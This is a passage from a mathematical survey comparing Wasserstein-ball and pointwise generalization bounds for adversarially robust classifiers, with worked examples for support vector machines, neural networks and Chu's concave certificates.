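The left-hand side is the average loss under a pointwise attack with $\varepsilon=\rho$. A distributional adversary can copy that attack, which gives the first inequality, and duality gives the second. Both hold with certainty, so one can try many multipliers and keep the smallest bound. As in training, the inner maximisation has to be accurate, so the guarantee is computable only when $\lambda$ is large enough, and the bound is tight only at small radii.

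The inequality concerns the test examples themselves, but for a trained model it takes little to extend it to the population. If $f$ and $\lambda$ do not depend on the test set, the penalised losses of the test examples are independent numbers between 0 and $M$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all radii at once,

$$R_\rho(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}\varphi_{\lambda,f}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

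With 10,000 test examples, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.012, however many weights the network has. But such a bound applies only to one finished model, evaluated on data held back from training. Unlike a covering-number bound, it doesn't show how many training examples a learner needs for minimising the worst-case risk on the sample to give a low worst-case risk under $P$.

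## Using a Wasserstein ball to bound pointwise attacks, 2018 to 2019

In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) applied Lee and Raginsky's theory to attackers who can move each data point by at most $\varepsilon$. The attacked distribution lies in a Wasserstein ball around the original distribution, so an upper bound on the worst-case risk over that ball also bounds the risk under the pointwise attack.

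### The attack as a transport map

Fix a hypothesis with loss $f$. For every example $(x,y)$, let $x^*$ be the point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ at which $f(\cdot,y)$ is largest, and let $T_f(x,y)=(x^*,y)$. Applying this map to examples drawn from $P$ produces a new distribution $P_f$, whose ordinary risk is the pointwise adversarial risk:

$$R(P_f,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x',y).$$

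Pairing each example with its image under $T_f$ gives a transport plan from $P$ to $P_f$, though perhaps not the cheapest one. No pair is more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so

$$W_p(P,P_f)\le\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|x^*-x\|^p\big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } p\ge1.$$

The map depends on $f$, so each hypothesis is evaluated on a different distribution, while standard learning theory assumes a single one. But every $P_f$ lies in the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $P$, so the worst-case risk over the ball bounds the risk under each one.

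The argument works for any set of allowed perturbations if the radius is the largest distance they can move a point, measured in the metric that defines $W_p$. This radius can depend heavily on the metric. An attack that changes each of 784 pixels by up to 0.1 can move an image by at most 0.1 in the maximum norm, but by up to $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ in Euclidean distance. A bound for Euclidean balls therefore needs a radius of 2.8, and a ball of that size also contains attacks that change a few pixels by far more than 0.1.

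### When the two risks are equal

The pointwise risk equals the worst-case risk over a $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. By definition, $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when some transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ moves zero mass farther than $\varepsilon$. Under such a plan, the loss at each destination is at most the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the origin, so $R(Q,f)$ is at most the pointwise risk. This bound is attained because $P_f$ lies in the ball and its risk equals the pointwise risk.

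This second step assumes that the worst point $x^*$ exists and that the worst-case loss has a well-defined expectation, but neither is guaranteed. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give the example of a classifier with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker can cause an error at every point within $\varepsilon$ of the region where the classifier errs. Even if that region is a Borel set (the kind of set to which probability theory usually assigns a probability), enlarging it by $\varepsilon$ may produce a set that is not Borel.

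The enlarged region is still an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to such sets. Using this extension, Pydi and Jog prove the identity for every loss that is upper semi-analytic in the input, meaning that the set where the loss exceeds any given threshold is analytic. All Borel-measurable losses qualify, so this excludes little of practical interest. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, a measurable map such as $T_f$ attains the worst case.

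Pydi and Jog keep the labels fixed and place a separate $W_\infty$ ball around the input distribution of each class. If the metric adds 1 to the distance when labels differ, a $W_\infty$ budget below 1 also prevents label changes, because no mass can move that far. For finite $p$, the adversary can flip the labels of a fraction $\varepsilon^p$ of the examples.

Their theorem covers finitely many labels. In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) prove the same identity for real-valued labels, as in regression, when the loss and the predictor are continuous. *Concave Certificates* allows transport costs that are not metrics, and shows that the $W_\infty$ risk around the sample is at least the pointwise risk at $\varepsilon$ and at most the pointwise risk at any slightly larger budget.

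### The price of a finite $p$

The $p$-th-power average of a set of distances, taken to the power $1/p$, cannot fall as $p$ rises. Hence $W_1\le W_2\le\dots\le W_\infty$, and at a given radius a higher $p$ gives a smaller ball. Writing $R_{\varepsilon,p}$ for the worst-case risk over a $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, we get

$$\text{pointwise risk}=R_{\varepsilon,\infty}(P,f)\le\dots\le R_{\varepsilon,2}(P,f)\le R_{\varepsilon,1}(P,f).$$

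Tu and colleagues use $p=1$, which gives the loosest of these upper bounds. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2019), one reviewer asked why they discuss only this case and whether it is the tightest. The published paper gives exposition as the reason. Another reason to favour $p=1$ is technical: for any $p>1$, Lee and Raginsky's limit on the optimal multiplier grows without bound as the radius approaches zero.

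Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, call distributional robustness a relatively conservative way to handle pointwise attacks. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and hinge loss $\max\{0,1-y\,w\cdot x\}$, a Euclidean attack of radius $\varepsilon$ raises the training loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$ times the share of examples with positive loss after the attack. The increase is zero if every example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Even then, a $W_1$ adversary with the same radius can add the full $\varepsilon\|w\|$ when inputs are unbounded, by moving a tiny share of the mass very far across the boundary and leaving the rest in place.

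### An interval for the optimal multiplier

Tu and colleagues keep Lee and Raginsky's other assumptions but replace the common Lipschitz constant with a weaker condition. For every $f$ in $F$ and every $z$, there must be a constant $\lambda_{f,z}$ such that

$$f(z')-f(z)\le\lambda_{f,z}\,d(z,z')\quad\text{for all } z'.$$

The constant may vary with the hypothesis and the starting point, and it limits only increases in loss. The condition allows some jumps. For example, the loss of the hypothesis $f_1$ jumps from 0 to 10 at the point 1. From a point $z<1$, the loss can rise by 10 over a distance of $1-z$, so $\lambda_{f_1,z}=10/(1-z)$ is enough. From a point $z\ge 1$, the loss cannot rise further.

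Next, consider the adversary's average gain on the sample after it pays for its moves,

$$\psi(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)-f(z)\big].$$

This gain falls as $\lambda$ rises. Let $\lambda^+$ be the smallest multiplier at which it is zero, so that moving a training example gains nothing. The optimal multiplier minimises $\lambda\varepsilon+\psi(\lambda)$. It cannot exceed $\lambda^+$, because beyond that value $\psi$ stays at zero while $\lambda\varepsilon$ keeps growing. It also cannot be so small that $\psi(\lambda)>\lambda^+\varepsilon$, because the objective equals $\lambda^+\varepsilon$ at $\lambda^+$. Let $\lambda^-$ be the largest multiplier with $\psi(\lambda)=\lambda^+\varepsilon$, or 0 if there is none. The optimum then lies in $[\lambda^-,\lambda^+]$. For budgets of at least $M/\lambda^+$, Tu and colleagues use the interval $[0,M/\varepsilon]$ instead.

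For $f_1$ and the ten training examples 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, the example nearest the jump is 0.05 away, so $\lambda^+=10/0.05=200$. At $\varepsilon=0.03$ the interval is $[8,200]$, which contains the optimal multiplier of 40. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ it narrows to $[160,200]$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, $\lambda^-$ approaches $\lambda^+$, so the interval for this hypothesis and this sample shrinks to a point.

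A uniform bound needs one interval that works for every hypothesis and every sample, so Tu and colleagues take the union of all the individual intervals and write $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ for its length. Lee and Raginsky's product cover of losses and multipliers then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in $F$,

$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(P,f)\le R_{\varepsilon,1}(P_n,f)+\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon\,\mathrm{diam}(Z)}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

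(The factor $12\sqrt\pi$, about 21, is slightly too small. A cover of an interval needs a whole number of points, and rounding up raises the factor to about 26.)

### The bound on pointwise risk

The left-hand side is at least the pointwise risk under $P$. Duality also splits the worst-case risk around the sample into the training loss and the adversary's contribution:

$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(P_n,f)=R(P_n,f)+\min_{\lambda\ge0}\{\lambda\varepsilon+\psi(\lambda)\}\le R(P_n,f)+\lambda^+\varepsilon.$$

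Substituting either expression gives the two forms of Tu and colleagues' adversarial risk bound.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the pointwise risk under $P$, but the right-hand side contains the $W_1$ risk on the sample, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the pointwise risk on the sample, so the theorem does not bound its generalization gap. The two risks can differ even with unlimited data. For $f_1$ at a budget of 0.02, the $W_1$ risk under $P$ is ten times the pointwise risk.

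Tu and colleagues suggest training on the sum of the ordinary loss and $\lambda^+\varepsilon$. Since $\lambda^+$ is intractable, they would replace it with an upper bound multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen by grid search.

### Support vector machines, networks and PCA

A linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss. Suppose that inputs have Euclidean norm at most $r$ and weights have norm at most $b$, and that changing a label adds 1 to the distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pointwise risk of every such classifier is then at most

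$$R(P_n,f)+\lambda^+\varepsilon+\frac{144\,br\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda_\varepsilon(2r+1)}{\sqrt n}+(1+br)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\lambda^+\le\max_i\{2y_i\,w\cdot x_i,\;\|w\|\}$. The norm $\|w\|$ limits how fast the loss can rise as an input moves. The other entry comes from flipping a label, which a pointwise attacker cannot do. It appears only because the $W_1$ ball allows such changes.

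For $b=r=1$ and the input dimension and sample size of MNIST ($d=784$, $n=60{,}000$), the covering term is $144\times28/245$, or about 16.5, although no loss in this class exceeds 2. The covering term falls to 2 only at about 4.1 million examples. The confidence term is 0.01 at $\delta=0.05$, and the multiplier term is at most 0.52 because $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ cannot exceed 2. Almost all of the bound therefore comes from covering a 784-dimensional ball of weights in the sup norm.

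A more careful calculation helps only a little. Tu and colleagues replace an integral of about 0.47 with 1, and Lee and Raginsky's estimate for the same kind of class halves the covering term to 8.2, which is still four times the largest possible loss. By comparison, the complexity terms in Khim and Loh's direct bound on the pointwise risk add up to less than 0.01 for these norms and a budget of 0.1.

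For deep networks, Tu and colleagues use a ramp loss. It is 0 when the correct class outscores every other class by at least a margin $\gamma$, 1 when some other class scores higher, and linear in between. Let layer $i$ have an activation function with Lipschitz constant $a_i$ and a weight matrix with spectral norm at most $s_i$ (the most it can stretch a vector) and Frobenius norm at most $b_i$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries). The covering term is then

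$$\frac{288\,r\,W}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_i a_i s_i\;\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{b_i/s_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $W$ is the largest layer width, including the input. For 784-pixel images $W$ is at least 784. Even for a network with two layers, and with $r$, $\gamma$ and all the norms and Lipschitz constants equal to 1, the term is about 3,700 at $n=60{,}000$, for a loss that never exceeds 1.

The network bound has no separate factor for the number of classes, which Tu and colleagues count as an advantage over Khim and Loh's multiclass result. However, the output layer counts towards $W$, so the number of classes affects the bound once it exceeds every other width. The preprint also treats principal component analysis. The loss there is the squared error in reconstructing $m$-dimensional data of norm at most $r$ from a $k$-dimensional projection, and the covering term is $576\,r^2k\sqrt m/\sqrt n$.

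Tu and colleagues acknowledge two sources of looseness in their bounds. They take the worst distribution in the whole ball to avoid computing the transport map, and for some problems the actual map might give a tighter bound. They also use covering numbers where they could have worked with the Rademacher complexity directly. In the 2018 preprint, they call the resulting dependence on dimension unavoidable within their method and speculate that Rademacher complexity could remove it. One NeurIPS reviewer found it difficult to guess how tight the bounds are, or whether they could guide network design.

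### Does the extra term vanish at small budgets?

For $p=1$, the multiplier term in Lee and Raginsky's bound is the same at every radius. Tu and colleagues present $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ as an improvement because their term disappears when there is no adversary. In the preprint, they claim that their term vanishes as $\varepsilon\to\infty$ or at $\varepsilon=0$. In the 2019 NeurIPS version, they claim that setting $\varepsilon=0$ removes the term and recovers the usual risk bound.

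At exactly $\varepsilon=0$ this is right. The term $\lambda\varepsilon$ is then zero for every $\lambda$, so any multiplier from $\lambda^+$ upwards is optimal. If the losses share a Lipschitz constant, one large multiplier suits all hypotheses and samples, and the proof needs no interval. (The covering term that remains, $48\,C(F)/\sqrt n$, is still twice the one in the ordinary bound.)

This freedom disappears at any positive budget. Each hypothesis's optimal multiplier lies close to its own $\lambda^+$, which differs between hypotheses. In the support vector machine with unit norms, the hypothesis $w=0$ has loss 1 everywhere, so its optimal multiplier is 0. For a hypothesis with $\|w\|=1$ and a training example at $x=yw$, flipping the label raises the loss from 0 to 2 at a transport cost of 1, so $\lambda^+=2$. The union of intervals runs from 0 to 2, and $\Lambda_\varepsilon=2$ for every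 $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The extra term therefore stays at 0.52 however small $\varepsilon$ becomes, and drops to zero only at $\varepsilon=0$.

The claim would still fail without the label flips, because hypotheses with different $\|w\|$ would need different multipliers. Even a class with a single hypothesis can need different multipliers, because the union also runs over samples. If every training example lies where $f$ is largest, the adversary cannot increase $f$ and the optimal multiplier is 0. If an example lies at the start of the steepest rise in $f$, $\lambda^+$ equals the Lipschitz constant of $f$. Therefore, for a class whose smallest common Lipschitz constant is $L$, $\Lambda_\varepsilon=L$ whenever $0<\varepsilon<M/L$, the same value as in Lee and Raginsky. In this range, Tu and colleagues' bound improves only the numerical constant, although they describe it as always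 better in the published version.

For larger budgets, $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ falls as $M/\varepsilon$. For the support vector machine, this happens only when $\varepsilon>1$, where a $W_1$ adversary can already flip every label.

Under the weaker Lipschitz condition alone, the bound is even worse for small budgets. Training examples can lie arbitrarily close to the jump in $f_1$, so $\lambda^+$ has no upper limit across samples and only the cap $M/\varepsilon$ remains. Then $\Lambda_\varepsilon=10/\varepsilon$, and the bound goes to infinity as $\varepsilon\to0$. Tu and colleagues had criticised the first version of Lee and Raginsky's bound for this behaviour.

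For Lipschitz losses, a small pointwise budget does cost little, and the simple Lipschitz bound on the worst-case risk is enough to prove it. Only the Lipschitz constant $L_x$ for moves of the input matters here, because the label stays fixed, and the attack adds at most $L_x\varepsilon$ to the ordinary risk, as Liu and colleagues (2023) note for attacks in the maximum norm. Adding this to the ordinary generalization bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $f$ in $F$,

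$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x',y)\le R(P_n,f)+L_x\varepsilon+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This bound has no multipliers or label flips, and it does approach the ordinary bound as $\varepsilon\to0$. Its covering term is half as large as the one from the Wasserstein argument, but for the support vector machine with unit norms the term is still about 4.1, twice the largest possible loss.

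## Wasserstein and pointwise bounds compared, 2018 to 2026

Adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on their training data yet fail against attacks on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network that classified about 96% of its training photographs correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test photographs. To explain such gaps, Yin and colleagues and, independently, Khim and Loh studied the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses directly, without using a Wasserstein ball. Unlike Tu and colleagues' theorem, their bounds for linear models have the pointwise risk on both sides, so they limit the generalization gap of ordinary adversarial training.

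### Direct bounds for linear models

A linear classifier with weights $w$ has margin $y\,w\cdot x$ on an example $x$ with label $y=\pm1$. An adversary who can move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_r$ norm lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest value of $w\cdot v$ over all $v$ with $\|v\|_r\le1$. The dual norm is the Euclidean norm for $r=2$ and the sum of the absolute weights for $r=\infty$. If the loss falls as the margin rises, the worst-case loss is the loss at the margin $y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

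Suppose that inputs have Euclidean norm at most $r_0$, and that weights have Euclidean norm at most $b$ and dual norm at most $b_*$. For a loss $f$ between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the margin, Khim and Loh prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\sup_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}f(x',y)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{\|x'-x_i\|_r\le\varepsilon}f(x',y_i)+\frac{2br_0}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon b_*}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

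The term that grows with $\varepsilon$ comes from the shift $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which is the same for every example but differs between classifiers. This variation between classifiers can increase the class's correlation with random signs whenever the signs do not sum to zero. The average of the signs is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Yin and colleagues study attacks in the maximum norm on classifiers whose weights have $\ell_s$ norm at most $b_s$. The attack adds at most $\varepsilon b_s d^{1-1/s}/\sqrt n$ to the Rademacher complexity, and they prove a matching lower bound up to a constant factor. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the upper bound to attacks in any $\ell_r$ norm. As *Concave Certificates* restates their result, the extra term is

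$$\frac{\varepsilon b_s}{\sqrt n}\,\max\{d^{\,1-1/r-1/s},\,1\}.$$

With a Euclidean constraint on the weights, the dimension factor is 1 for Euclidean attacks and $\sqrt d$ for maximum-norm attacks, which is 28 for MNIST images. Constraining the sum of the weights' absolute values ($s=1$) removes the factor for every attack norm. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest penalising this sum, and in their MNIST experiments the penalty reduced the adversarial generalization error.

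Even with its factor of $\sqrt d$, the term added by an attack can be small compared with the ordinary term. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, an image can have Euclidean norm $\sqrt d$, so the ordinary term is already $2b\sqrt{d/n}$. An attack of size 0.1 on each pixel adds $0.1\,b\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 5% of the ordinary term.

The lower bound also concerns Rademacher complexity, and the generalization gap can be smaller. The shift $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ has the same average under $P$ and $P_n$, so it cancels from the gap between average margins, however large $\varepsilon$ is. With the hinge loss it still matters, because it changes which examples incur a loss, but only up to a point. Subtracting the shift from the attacked hinge loss leaves $\max\{-\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\,1-y\,w\cdot x\}$. No margin exceeds $br_0$, so increasing the shift beyond $br_0$ no longer changes this function. Symmetrisation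 then bounds the expected largest gap by

$$\frac{2br_0+\min\{\varepsilon b_*,\,br_0\}}{\sqrt n},$$

which stops growing with $\varepsilon$ and never exceeds $3br_0/\sqrt n$.

### Direct bounds for networks

For a network there is no simple formula for the worst perturbation. Khim and Loh obtain an upper bound by giving the adversary more freedom. It may choose a separate perturbation for every path from the input to the output, so a network with two hidden layers of two units each receives four perturbed copies of the input. For $D$ hidden layers the complexity term is

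$$\frac{2A\,(a_F\,r_0+a_*\,\varepsilon)\big(\sqrt{2D\log2}+1\big)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $a_F$ bounds the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix, and $a_*$ bounds the dual norms of its rows. $A$ is the product, over the later layers, of each layer's bound on the sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. The bound has no explicit width factor, but these sums can grow with width. The training loss in the bound is measured against the path-by-path adversary and may be well above the pointwise risk on the sample.

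Yin and colleagues prove that, for networks of rectified linear units whose weight matrices have spectral norms with product at most $s$, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times $s\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. Known upper bounds without an attack grow only logarithmically with dimension. Like the linear lower bound, this result bounds the complexity rather than the generalization gap. For networks with one hidden layer, they replace the worst-case loss with an upper bound computable in polynomial time. If the absolute values of the first-layer weights have a bounded sum, the $\varepsilon$ term in the resulting guarantee has no dimension factor.

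Xiao and colleagues extended the analysis to deep networks in 2022. As *Concave Certificates* quotes their result, a network with $K$ layers of width $h$ has, besides the weight norms, the factor

$$\frac{(\text{data diameter}+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{K\log K}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here the budget $\varepsilon$ is only added to the data diameter, so with a diameter of 28, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 increases the factor by less than 0.4%.

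The table compares the complexity terms of these bounds with those of the Wasserstein bounds.

| Bound | Effect of the budget | Complexity measure | Input dimension | Depth and width | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Raginsky, $W_p$ | None for $p=1$; grows as $\rho^{-(p-1)}$ for $p>1$ | Entropy integral, sup norm | Through the entropy integral, $L$ and the diameter | Through the entropy integral and $L$ | Bounded data and losses; common Lipschitz constant $L$ |
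| Tu and colleagues, $W_1$ bound on pointwise risk | Constant for small positive budgets if losses are Lipschitz, then falls as $1/\varepsilon$ | Entropy integral, sup norm | $\sqrt d$ for support vector machines; at least $d$ for networks | Largest width, norm products and a squared sum over layers | Bounded data and losses; limited growth of the loss from each point |
| Khim and Loh, linear | Adds $\varepsilon b_*/\sqrt n$ | Rademacher complexity | Only through norms | Not applicable | Bounded inputs and weights; loss monotone in the margin |
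| Yin and colleagues, linear, maximum norm | Adds $\varepsilon b_s d^{1-1/s}/\sqrt n$ | Rademacher complexity, with matching lower bound | $d^{1-1/s}$ | Not applicable | Weights bounded in $\ell_s$; loss monotone in the margin |
| Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, linear, any $\ell_r$ | Adds a term linear in $\varepsilon$ | Rademacher complexity | None if $1/r+1/s\ge1$ | Not applicable | Weights bounded in $\ell_s$ |
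| Khim and Loh, networks | Adds a term linear in $\varepsilon$ | Rademacher complexity against the path-by-path adversary | Only through norms | $\sqrt D$ and norm products | Bounded inputs and weights; monotone activations |
| Xiao and colleagues, networks | Linear in diameter plus $\varepsilon$ | Adversarial Rademacher complexity | Through the data diameter | $h\sqrt{K\log K}$ and norm products | Bounded data and weights |

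The direct linear bounds are numerically much smaller, but only the Wasserstein bounds have a complexity term that does not grow with the budget. Tu and colleagues emphasise this contrast, which is surprising at first because the $W_1$ adversary is stronger than the pointwise one. A linear classifier with the hinge loss shows how it can happen.

### Three margins

Suppose the adversary can move inputs without limit but cannot change labels, and the weights are scaled so that $\|w\|_*=1$. Three equally weighted examples with margins 0.5, 1.2 and 3 have hinge losses of 0.5, 0 and 0, so the ordinary risk is about 0.167.

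A pointwise adversary with budget 0.3 lowers the margins to 0.2, 0.9 and 2.7. The losses become 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the risk is 0.3. Much of the budget has no effect, because the second example incurs no loss until its margin has fallen by 0.2, and the third example's margin stays well above 1.

A $W_1$ adversary with the same budget can move the examples by a total distance of 0.9. It moves only the first example, whose loss rises over the whole distance. That example then has margin $-0.4$ and loss 1.4. The risk becomes about 0.467, an increase of exactly 0.3, which equals the radius.

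This holds for any distribution whose margins have a finite mean. The hinge loss has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|_*$ in the input, so the $W_1$ risk is at most $R(P,f)+\rho\|w\|_*$. To approach this value, the adversary takes a small share $s$ of the mass, chosen without regard to margin, and moves it a distance $\rho/s$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Writing $m$ for the original margin, the risk rises by at least

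$$\rho\|w\|_*-s\,\mathbb{E}\max\{0,\,m-1\}.$$

The second term is the part of the budget spent on bringing margins down to 1, and it vanishes as $s$ goes to 0. Hence

$$R_\rho(P,f)=R(P,f)+\rho\|w\|_*,\qquad R_\rho(P_n,f)=R(P_n,f)+\rho\|w\|_*.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the adversary:

$$R_\rho(P,f)-R_\rho(P_n,f)=R(P,f)-R(P_n,f).$$

For every classifier and every radius, the gap under a $W_1$ attack is the ordinary gap.

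The pointwise risk lacks this property because its increase depends on how many margins lie just above 1, and a sample can contain too many or too few of them. Suppose the three margins are equally likely in the population, and a sample of three contains 0.5, 3 and 3. The ordinary risk is 0.167 in both the population and the sample, so the ordinary gap is zero.

| Budget | $W_1$ risk, population and sample | Pointwise risk, population | Pointwise risk, sample | Pointwise gap |
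|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 1.167 | 0.767 | 0.500 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 2.167 | 1.433 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 3.167 | 2.433 | 1.833 | 0.600 |

The pointwise gap starts to grow once the attack reaches the example with margin 1.2, which is not in the sample. From a budget of 2 onwards, no example has a margin above 1, and the gap stays at 0.6, the difference between the average margins.

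The exact cancellation is also specific to $p=1$. A $W_2$ adversary's budget limits squared distance, so moving one point a long way uses more of the budget than spreading the same total distance over several points of equal mass. At radius 0.3, the adversary moves the first example and about 69% of the second example's mass by 0.4 each. The $W_2$ risk is then about 0.346 in the population and 0.340 in the sample, a gap of about 0.006.

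### Bounded inputs, and a risk that still grows

If the inputs are bounded, the $W_1$ adversary can move each example only a limited distance. Let each input be a number between $-3$ and 3, with $w=1$ and all labels equal to 1, so the inputs are the margins. The first example can move at most 3.5, which takes a radius of about 1.17. Up to that radius, the formula still holds in both the population and the sample. At $\rho=2$, the adversary also has to move examples that start with zero loss. The $W_1$ risk is then 2.13 in the population and 1.89 in the sample, a gap of 0.24. At a radius of about 5.2, the adversary can move every example to $-3$, where the loss is 4, and the gap is zero again.

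The simple formula also depends on labels being fixed. If changing a label counts as moving a distance of 1, flipping the label of the example with margin 3 raises its loss from 0 to 4, while moving an input by the same distance raises its loss by at most 1, so the formula fails. Lee and Raginsky's bound for $p=1$ still applies when inputs are bounded and labels can change, but it is only an upper bound on the excess risk.

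A gap that does not depend on the budget says nothing about the size of the risk. In the unbounded example, the $W_1$ risk at $\rho=1$ is 1.167, which is worse than the risk of the classifier with $w=0$, whose loss is always 1. A learner that minimises $R(P_n,f)+\rho\|w\|_*$ shrinks its weights as $\rho$ grows, and $w=0$ becomes optimal once

$$\rho\ge\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i\Big\|_r.$$

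For the three inputs above, $w$ reaches 0 at a budget of about 1.57. The learner then has no generalization gap, but only because it outputs 0 for every input. Pointwise adversarial training reaches $w=0$ at the same budget, because for very small weights every margin is below 1 and both adversaries add the same amount to the loss.

### Growth rates instead of Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz bound is exact for this linear example, but it can be very loose for other losses. In *Concave Certificates*, Hong Chu replaces the Lipschitz constant with a growth-rate function, the largest increase in loss that an adversary can cause by moving an example at most a distance $t$:

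$$\Delta_f(z,t)=\sup\{f(z')-f(z):\,d(z,z')\le t\}.$$

The pointwise risk on the sample is the training loss plus the average of $\Delta_f(z_i,\varepsilon)$. For a $W_p$ ball with finite $p$, Chu proves that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{t\ge\rho}\Big(\frac{\rho}{t}\Big)^p\Delta_f(z_i,t)\;\le\;R_\rho(P_n,f)-R(P_n,f)\;\le\;G_f(\rho^p).$$

The function $G_f$ is the least concave function that lies on or above $u\mapsto\max_i\Delta_f(z_i,u^{1/p})$.

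For the lower bound, the adversary gives every example the same transport budget and moves a fraction $(\rho/t)^p$ of each example's mass a distance $t$. For the upper bound, a move of length $t$ raises the loss by at most $G_f(t^p)$. Because $G_f$ is concave, the average increase is at most $G_f$ evaluated at the average transport cost, which cannot exceed $\rho^p$. The argument does not require the loss to be differentiable or Lipschitz, or the data space to be bounded.

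For the three margins at $\rho=0.3$, the lower and upper bounds both equal the true increase of 0.3 when $p=1$. When $p=2$, the true increase is 0.179, the lower bound is 0.141, and the upper bound is 0.3. The upper bound is loose in this case because it treats every example as if it were as vulnerable as the most vulnerable one.

The bounds also apply to a discontinuous loss, such as that of the hypothesis $f_1$, which jumps from 0 to 10 at the point 1. For the ten training examples 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 and a $W_1$ radius of 0.03, the worst-case risk is 2.4, which lies between Chu's bounds of 1.28 and 6. The Lipschitz bound is infinite.

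Computing exact growth rates for a deep network is usually intractable. Chu therefore uses an "adversarial score", a concave function that bounds the growth at every input, and combines the layers' scores into a single score for the network. For a layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the score in the maximum norm never exceeds 1. At a distance of 10 it is 0.99, while the Lipschitz estimate is 2.5.

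Chu tested the score on a small network trained to predict the travel time to the city centre from each of 1,000 locations in Madrid's road network. The network used tanh units, which also saturate. At a budget of 0.001, the score gave a much tighter certificate than the Lipschitz constant throughout training. It was also more stable than an estimate from the loss gradient, which can fall below the true worst case.

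### Adversarial complexity without depth and width

Chu also uses growth rates to compare the complexity of the worst-case losses with that of the ordinary losses. Write $F_\varepsilon$ for the class of pointwise worst-case losses. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus its growth, so

$$\big|\mathfrak R_n(F_\varepsilon)-\mathfrak R_n(F)\big|\le\mathfrak R_n\big(\{\Delta_f(\cdot,\varepsilon):f\in F\}\big)\le\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta_f(z_i,\varepsilon),$$

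with all complexities taken on the given sample. For the outputs of linear models, the growth $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is the same at every example, and the last bound improves to $\varepsilon b_*/\sqrt n$. This recovers the upper bounds of Yin and colleagues and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri.

For a multilayer network, Chu bounds the difference by $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, with no separate factor for width, depth or data diameter. The product can still grow with depth. If each of 96 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.1, the product is about 9,400.

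The larger drawback is that the bound on the difference loses the factor $1/\sqrt n$, so for a fixed attack budget it does not shrink as the sample grows. Chu describes this as trading $1/\sqrt n$ for a budget of order $n^{-1/d}$, but an attacker's budget does not shrink when the learner collects more data. The rate $n^{-1/d}$ describes the distance between $P$ and $P_n$. It belongs to a different result in the same paper, which bounds the ordinary generalization gap by $\sup_f G_f(\rho)$ with $p=1$ whenever $P$ lies within distance $\rho$ of the sample.

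Chu illustrates the two rates with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, with width and input dimension 12,288) and a billion samples. The factor $h\sqrt{K\log K}/\sqrt n$ from Xiao and colleagues is about 8.13, and $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.998. Both figures omit constants and weight norms, so they are useful for comparing scaling but not the actual bounds. Halving the first takes four times as much data, compared with $2^{12288}$ times as much for the second.

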